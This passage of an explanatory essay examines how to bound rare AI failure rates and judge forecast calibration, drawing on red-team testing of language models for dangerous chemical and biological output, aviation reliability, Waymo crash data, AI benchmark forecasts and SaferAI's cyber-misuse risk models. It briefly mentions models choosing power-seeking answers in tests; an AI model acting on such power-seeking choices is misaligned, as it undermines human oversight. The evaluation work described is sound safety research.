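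Researchers tested the method on 100,000 prompts that a language model wrote for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

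The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues give single figures without intervals and list uncertainty estimates as future work. A developer who treated "within a factor of ten" as a 90% interval would have made the interval too narrow.

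Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also gave good forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

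This is better evidence than a test without failures alone, because Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against outcomes. But the larger sets of prompts were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, and both came from the same source. They did not study users who adapt or whose requests differ from the test prompts. Their method helps account for the number of uses, but not for differences between testing and use.

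### How much testing very low failure rates require

Aviation regulators wanted critical flight systems to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed why tests cannot establish a rate that low. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

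Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs and found that, to reach the target, testers would have to find bugs so rare that the last one alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear.

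Evidence from earlier systems helps only a little. Suppose a company has built ten systems with the same method and all ten met their safety targets. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after n successes in n systems, someone who began with no opinion about the method should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. For ten systems, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation assumes the new system is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, which is doubtful for an AI model much more capable than its predecessors.

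Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because developers can run many conversations at once and much faster than users would, so three million tests may be feasible. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, and stress that they never claimed a fixed numerical limit. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is reliable. If an automated grader misses half of all harmful answers, the true upper limit is twice the calculated one.

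Faster testing is not enough to show that a system meets the most demanding targets. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of 10^-7 a year. By the rule of three, tests alone would have to cover the equivalent of 30 million years of use without a catastrophe to show that a system meets that limit.

### Adding prior confidence

The share of passing systems whose failure rate is below a 95% limit can be much lower than 95%. Suppose 1,000 systems each face 1,000 tests. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 fail 0.5% of the time, which is above the limit of 0.3%. About seven of the 990 will pass every test by luck, along with the ten that never fail, so about 7 of the 17 systems that pass have a failure rate above the limit. To judge a system that has passed, one also needs to know how likely its failure rate was to be below the limit before it was tested.

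Bayesian statisticians express this as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests. Few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the distribution's shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, in which the engineer states only a confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

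With no failures in n tests, the least favourable prior puts the good systems exactly at g, where they are most likely to fail a test, and the bad ones just above the required rate p, where they are most likely to pass. The confidence that the true rate is at or below p is then at least

c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the required failure rate is one in a million, the developer's goal is one in ten million, and the developer wants to be 95% confident of meeting the requirement. A developer who starts with 90% confidence in having met the goal needs about 830,000 tests without a failure, far fewer than the three million under the rule of three. Starting from 50% confidence, the number is 3.3 million, and from 10% it is 5.7 million. The saving comes from the prior confidence, as Littlewood and Strigini had argued it must. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability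 targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

The method is conservative about everything except c. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing c on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be safe. Advanced AI models have little such history, so c is a judge's single probability estimate and may be badly calibrated. If a developer sets c at 90% when 50% would be right, 830,000 tests without a failure justify only 68% confidence.

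Later work drops the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a very long run of tests without a failure can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence. If the tests are independent, even a good system should eventually fail one. If they are in effect one test repeated, a system slightly worse than required is as likely to pass a million of them as to pass one. A longer run without a failure is therefore stronger evidence that the tests were repeating each other.

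### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars are an AI system with a record long enough to test. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash and mileage data. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. An exact 95% interval for a count of three extends up to about nine, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

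The record took years to become this informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes earlier comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 1.5 serious crashes over 7.1 million miles and would have a 22% chance of having none.

In three cities Waymo has had no serious crashes, so the rule of three applies:

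| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper limit, serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in all three cities. The data clearly show that its cars are safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, barely show it in Austin, and are too few to show it in Atlanta.

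The comparison depends on the human figures, which Waymo adjusted for where its cars drive. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious if the police report is not yet available. But ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer injury crashes, 81% fewer than human drivers had in the same areas, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that Waymo's cars tend to drive on slower streets. The results therefore apply to the roads where the cars operate, and they are an average over several years of changing software.

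Deaths are still too rare to test whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take close to 300 million miles without one. Waymo's record covers 271.3 million miles and includes at least one death. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit and killed by another vehicle. Even if that were the only death, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

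Developers collected this evidence by starting with a few cars and adding more as their safety record improved. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that gradual release is unavoidable, because any claim of very high reliability has a real chance of being wrong. This is tolerable for cars because a crash harms a few people at most, and the next million miles are much like the last million. Gradual release is a poor way to learn the failure rate of an AI system if a single failure could kill thousands.

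## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores since 2021

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, with a scoring rule. Researchers publish the benchmark scores of new AI models, so forecasts of these scores are among the easiest AI forecasts to check.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, tested language models. The other two benchmarks tested whether models could recognize objects in pictures altered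 to cause errors and actions in short videos.

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd's central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU the crowd expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the crowd's forecasts, outside its 90% intervals. The video score was somewhat higher than expected and the altered-picture score somewhat lower, but neither was as extreme. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would miss two or more of the four results about 5% of the time.

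Hypermind's software may have caused one of the misses, because it limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without this limit. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. A model reached that score in 2022.

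That model was Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% and came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, so the miss is weak evidence about where the centre of the forecast should have been. The forecasters should still have assigned more probability to a large jump, because the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

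In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. Hypermind's crowd forecast MATH well, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution. Steinhardt had warned that Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing advances should give about 74%. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated progress on both benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

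Steinhardt's two results are encouraging but are weak evidence of his coverage, since a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time would still have a 25% chance of being right both times.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

Researchers can sometimes show that a group's intervals are too narrow before anyone knows the answers. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the rest they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One of the range questions was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

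Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of the readers' ranges on this question could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to contain it, but many readers gave narrow ranges around different values.

The highest hit rate a group can achieve on any question is the largest share of its members' ranges that contain the same value. If five people answer 10–30%, 20–50%, 40–60%, 70–90% and 80–95%, no value lies inside more than two of these ranges, so the group's hit rate will be at most 40%.

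Calibrated people may occasionally disagree enough to produce a low limit on one question, so a single low limit does not prove that the group is badly calibrated. Over many questions, however, the group's hit rate cannot exceed the average of the limits. If everyone were calibrated, the hit rate on 90% intervals would approach 90%, so the average limit would have to be at least that high. Carlini reports overconfidence on every question, which is strong evidence that his readers' intervals were too narrow. Unexpected AI progress cannot explain this, since the limit holds for every possible outcome.

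A high limit does not show that forecasts are calibrated. If everyone in 2021 had given a range of about 8% to 20% for MATH, the ranges would have overlapped almost perfectly, but all of them would have missed the actual score.

The hit rates cannot be calculated yet, because the questions concern 2027 and 2030. But Carlini noted in February 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model probably already beat more than 90% of contestants, so any range for the programming question that ended well below 90% was already likely to miss.

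### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A larger survey has produced results, though only for central forecasts. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results:

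| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = a human expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
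| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, although these respondents expected faster AI progress than most people. Part of the error may come from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024 would still have given only $19.2 billion.

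The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings, which run from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be settled because OpenAI abolished that rating first. The average Brier score of the three settled forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But if the forecasts were right and the events independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so the score is little evidence against the respondents.

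The published results don't include intervals. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group forecast is the median of respondents' individual medians. The survey shows whether the central forecasts were too low or too high, but not whether respondents were calibrated. A group's median can also be close to the truth when most of its members' forecasts are far from it.

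### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had made more aggressive forecasts in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

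The 65% figure depends on how one groups the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group did not want one subject to dominate the result. An error in a published graph also affects how one prediction compares with the outcome. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the group's model actually implied.

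AI 2027 describes the course of events its writers thought most likely and gives no ranges for its numbers, so calibration in the sense used here doesn't apply to it. It does show that people who follow AI closely can overestimate the speed of progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of this kind, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. It collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Several of its questions already have answers, or can now only resolve above the median forecast.

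In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. According to a comment on the report, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous best models had solved one each. An exact 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from 12% to 62%. Some of the jump may therefore be luck, but forecasters were predicting the highest score anyone records, and they should have expected the best of many noisy results to be high.

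The same thing happened with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two.

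LEAP also asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 81%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, found by AI, with a computer-checked proof. This outcome is consistent with the 60% forecast, which rated the event more likely than not. The range from 30% to 81% measures disagreement among the experts, not how uncertain any one of them was, so it is not a probability interval.

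People often treat the spread between experts' forecasts as a probability interval, which makes the interval too narrow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A 90% interval based on the disagreement alone therefore omits about half of the variance. Under a normal curve, it would contain the true value only about three quarters of the time, even if the experts' combined uncertainty was exactly right.

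### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. By Todd's reckoning, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The AI 2027 scenario was comparatively accurate, as events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

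Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but the record had reached 53% a year before then.

Those two results fell outside his intervals. Three others, for METR's task lengths, the share of work tasks done with AI, and company revenue, fell inside. If these were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five results inside them about 8% of the time. If they were 80% intervals, that would happen about 26% of the time. Two of the three results inside the intervals were also provisional, because those forecasts were for the end of 2026. Todd's record is therefore weak evidence of whether his intervals are too narrow, though both misses were in the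 same direction.

### Why ten misses may amount to one mistake

The calculations above assume that each forecast is a separate test, but one advance in AI can raise many scores at once. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the middle of the AI Digest survey. This raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, above the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. Binksmith and colleagues report that, after the announcement, respondents also gave generally higher forecasts for the other benchmarks.

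About two thirds of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered after o3 was announced, so most had already seen the jump in scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. If the survey had closed a month earlier, the median would probably have been another large underestimate.

Epoch AI suggests that scores on the five benchmarks rise together because the benchmarks measure the same underlying capability. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, derived her benchmark forecasts for 2026 from a single composite index of capability, which she describes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. If the index rises faster than she expects, her forecasts will tend to be too low on every benchmark.

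Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. In early 2025, he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts for mathematics and programming were too low.

Correlation between errors has a large effect on a calibration test. Suppose a forecaster gives ten calibrated 90% intervals and the errors are normally distributed. If the errors are independent, the forecaster will miss five or more times in about one set out of 600. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, this happens in about one set out of 12. By the formula for related test prompts, ten forecasts with that correlation provide only as much evidence about the forecaster's average error as 1.2 independent ones. More benchmarks for the same year therefore add very little evidence, so it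 is more useful to add forecasts for other years or questions about things that depend less on general capability.

The errors are not perfectly correlated, however. In 2022, scores on MATH and MMLU were much higher than expected, while the score on altered pictures was lower. In 2025, the median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, and others gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because they expected companies to train their models specifically for it.

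### Too low or too narrow?

A low hit rate can come from overprecision, where the intervals are too narrow, or from bias, where they are centred in the wrong place. If errors follow a normal curve, 90% intervals that have the right width but are centred one standard deviation too low will contain the truth 74% of the time, and nearly all the misses will be above them. If the intervals are centred correctly but too narrow, about as many misses will fall above them as below, as happened with the finance executives' stock market forecasts.

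The misses on AI benchmarks look more like bias. Scores on MATH in 2022, MMLU in 2022 and 2023, and FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in Todd's forecasts were all above the forecast intervals. But the errors are correlated, so these five misses may reflect only two surprises, one in 2022–23 and one in 2025–26, which would be weak evidence of a permanent tendency to underestimate AI.

Forecasts have also been too high often enough that raising every forecast would not be a sound correction. AI 2027 and the respondents to the AI Digest survey gave forecasts that were too high. Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Steinhardt's central forecast for MATH in 2023 was also slightly too high. The direction of the error depends on who is forecasting, and superforecasters have been too low more consistently than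 people who work on AI.

The best direct evidence of overprecision comes from Carlini's survey. His readers' ranges overlapped so little that many of them must have been too narrow, as in the quizzes on general knowledge. If all the readers had made the same mistake about the speed of progress, their ranges would have been in the wrong place but would still have overlapped.

Forecasters may do better when they give probabilities for stated events, as people did in those quizzes. In January 2026 Cotra listed five things that she thought AI had an 80% chance each of doing by the end of the year, and five harder things that she gave a 20% chance each. If her probabilities were well calibrated, about four of the first five and one of the harder five would be expected to happen. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), by 13 August AI had clearly done two of the first five, including solving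 the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had arguably done one of the harder five, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal. These results are close to what her probabilities implied, although she thought that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. They are only mildly encouraging, because there were just ten forecasts and scoring several of them required judgement.

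Bias and overprecision are also harder to separate on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. In 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and a record cannot fall. A forecaster who expected 12.7% and wanted a symmetric interval could extend it only 5.8 points each way, to 18.5% at the top, even though almost all of the uncertainty was upward. Todd makes the related point that, near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

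Near the top of the scale, by contrast, a score has more room to fall below the forecast than to rise above it. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which left only 12 points above it, and the actual score was lower. Forecasters can allow for this asymmetry by working with the odds of solving a problem instead of the percentage solved. On MATH, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 14 in a year, while the crowd's central forecast implied a factor of two. A range of factors from 1 to 15 would have contained the result, though most people in 2021 would have thought it far too cautious.

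## A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks built on expert intervals

In December 2025 SaferAI, where Touzet and colleagues work on risk estimates, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents nine risk models that turn scores on hacking benchmarks into estimates of yearly damage in dollars, because a high score alone does not show how much damage criminals could do with an AI model.

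### From benchmark scores to dollars

Each risk model covers one scenario, which is a combination of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to governments that spy on each other. Others cover the sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, where attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. In every scenario, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors:

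number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

Murray and colleagues split the chance of success further by the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving from one computer to the next. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the probabilities of each step succeeding given that the previous one did.

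They first estimated every factor for attackers with no useful AI, using sources such as police reports, security companies' data and past cases. They then estimated how the factors change as AI improves, using tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, the estimator takes about five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each task, estimates the factor's value if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. Anyone with a new AI model's benchmark results can then look up the matching values.

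The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines uncertain quantities by random sampling. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the total damage. Rasmussen's team combined the failure rates of pumps and valves in much the same way for WASH-1400.

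In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The error bars cover only the middle half of each distribution, so even if the distributions are right, the true value should fall outside the bars half the time.

### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to answer up to 50 questions in each of two rounds, covering ten factors with five tasks per factor. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one such risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

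The group took several steps to reduce overprecision. It followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts choose the confidence level of each range. The group also gave the experts past rates, incident reports, forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. In an online workshop between the rounds, superforecasters questioned the experts' reasons. Afterwards, the simulation weighted all nine experts equally.

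These are sensible precautions, but one of the Great Barrier Reef experts was badly overprecise despite following the same protocol.

### What SaferAI could check

Nobody knows the true values of the factors, so Murray and colleagues could not count how many intervals contained them. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider intervals when they disagreed with the group. An expert who disagrees with eight equally well-informed colleagues has a reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the interval and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation is 1 if wider intervals always go with more distant guesses, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

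The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their interval widths sensibly, and others hardly adjusted them. Other answers also showed signs of carelessness. One expert put a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult.

The correlation measures whether an expert's answers make sense together (coherence), not whether the intervals contain the true values (coverage). Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and add that all the experts might be far from the truth. Suppose nine experts all estimate that there are about 50 gangs, with narrow intervals, when there are actually 400. The narrow intervals are coherent with the experts' agreement, but none of them contains the true number.

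The correlation also doesn't depend on how wide the intervals are overall. If an expert made every interval ten times narrower, their order from narrowest to widest would stay the same, and so would the rank correlation. An expert who scores 0.8 could therefore have almost any coverage, and one who scores 0.08 could still be calibrated, for example by giving similarly wide intervals throughout. Applying the overlap rule from Carlini's survey to the nine experts' intervals would be a better test. It also needs no outcomes, and it would at least put an upper limit on their hit rate.

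SaferAI also tested one of the experts who reviewed its estimates for attackers without AI. It replaced three of the twelve probabilities with false ones and gave false reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch bad estimates, but a wrong central value is probably easier to notice than a range that is too narrow.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They describe the results as illustrative and think comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, are more useful. In their companion paper, they suggest roughly checking a risk model against real events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual losses do not rise, something in the model is probably wrong.

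This check could expose a very bad estimate, but it would not show whether the intervals are calibrated. SaferAI's intervals are for expected damage, which is an average over all the ways a year could go. Actual damage in one year may be far from that average, especially if a few rare attacks cause most of the losses.

### How narrow inputs spread

If the ranges for the factors are too narrow, the range for the total will be too narrow by a much larger multiple. Suppose an expert gives each of the four factors a 90% range from a third of the median to three times the median, or about 17 to 150 for a median of 50 gangs. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal curve.

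Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The product of four factors is therefore twice as spread out on the logarithmic scale as each factor. Each factor's 90% range is threefold either side of its median, so the product's is 3², or ninefold. With a median of $100 million, the range is $11 million to $900 million.

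Suppose the threefold ranges contain the truth only half the time, which is about what many experimenters find for 90% intervals. On a normal curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, and half lie within 0.674. The real errors are therefore 1.645/0.674, or 2.44, times as large on the logarithmic scale as the expert thought. The correct 90% range for the total extends by a factor of 9^2.44, or about 210, on either side of the middle estimate, from about $470,000 to $21 billion.

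In this example, the original ninefold range would contain the true value half the time, just as the input ranges do. Combining the factors does not reduce coverage, but it makes the necessary correction much larger. Each input range has to grow from threefold to about 15-fold, and the total range from ninefold to 210-fold.

Errors shared across steps make the range wider still. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at avoiding detection. An expert who underestimates how much AI helps with one step will therefore probably underestimate how much it helps with others. The table gives the correct 90% range for the total, as a multiple either side of the median, when every input has a stated threefold range.

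| Real coverage of the inputs' 90% ranges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 32 |
| 80% | 17 | 86 |
| 50% | 210 | 4,800 |

Even calibrated inputs give a misleading total if the analyst wrongly assumes they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the ninefold range would contain the truth about 70% of the time instead of 90%. SaferAI's simulation partly addresses this problem by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, which preserves the difference between experts who generally give high estimates and those who generally give low ones. It does not account for a mistake that all nine experts share.

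When most of the uncertainty is upward, ranges that are too narrow also make the expected damage look too small. A lognormal distribution, for example, has a long upper tail that pulls its mean above its median. In the example with independent errors, the mean is about 2.4 times the median if the inputs are calibrated, but about 200 times the median if their ranges contain the true value only half the time. The effect would be much smaller in SaferAI's risk models, because their distributions have upper limits and a chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

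### Language models in place of experts

The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. To see how far it could trust these estimates, SaferAI also ran the model on the ransomware scenario.

The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk that the humans expected could be more than ten times the increase the model estimated. The language model gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for very capable AI. The humans became less certain as the hypothetical AI moved beyond anything that existed, which is reasonable, but the language model did not. Its five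 characters also agreed with each other more than the nine humans did, perhaps because the characters were too similar.

The narrow ranges visibly changed the results in one respect. The risk models implied that the AI of 2025 reduces expected damage from espionage by governments and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges. Where the range for attackers without AI was wide and lopsided, the language model often gave a narrower, more symmetric one for attackers with AI, which lowered the average.

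Narrower ranges would be an advantage if the language model's estimates were more accurate than the experts'. Researchers can test the model on questions with known answers to see whether its ranges contain the right answer as often as its stated confidence implies.

### Direct tests of language models' intervals

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval in *LLMs are Overconfident*. It is a set of rough estimation problems from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and each answer is a power of ten. They tested small, cheap models, whose 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Like the people Teigen and Jørgensen studied, it barely changed its intervals when asked for more confidence.

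Epstein and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of the range of possible answers, and so cuts off the extremes. Intervals they built from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned internally to each possible answer had hit rates of 85%, 89% and 90% at the same three levels. People, too, do better when they judge given values than when they produce the ends of a range.

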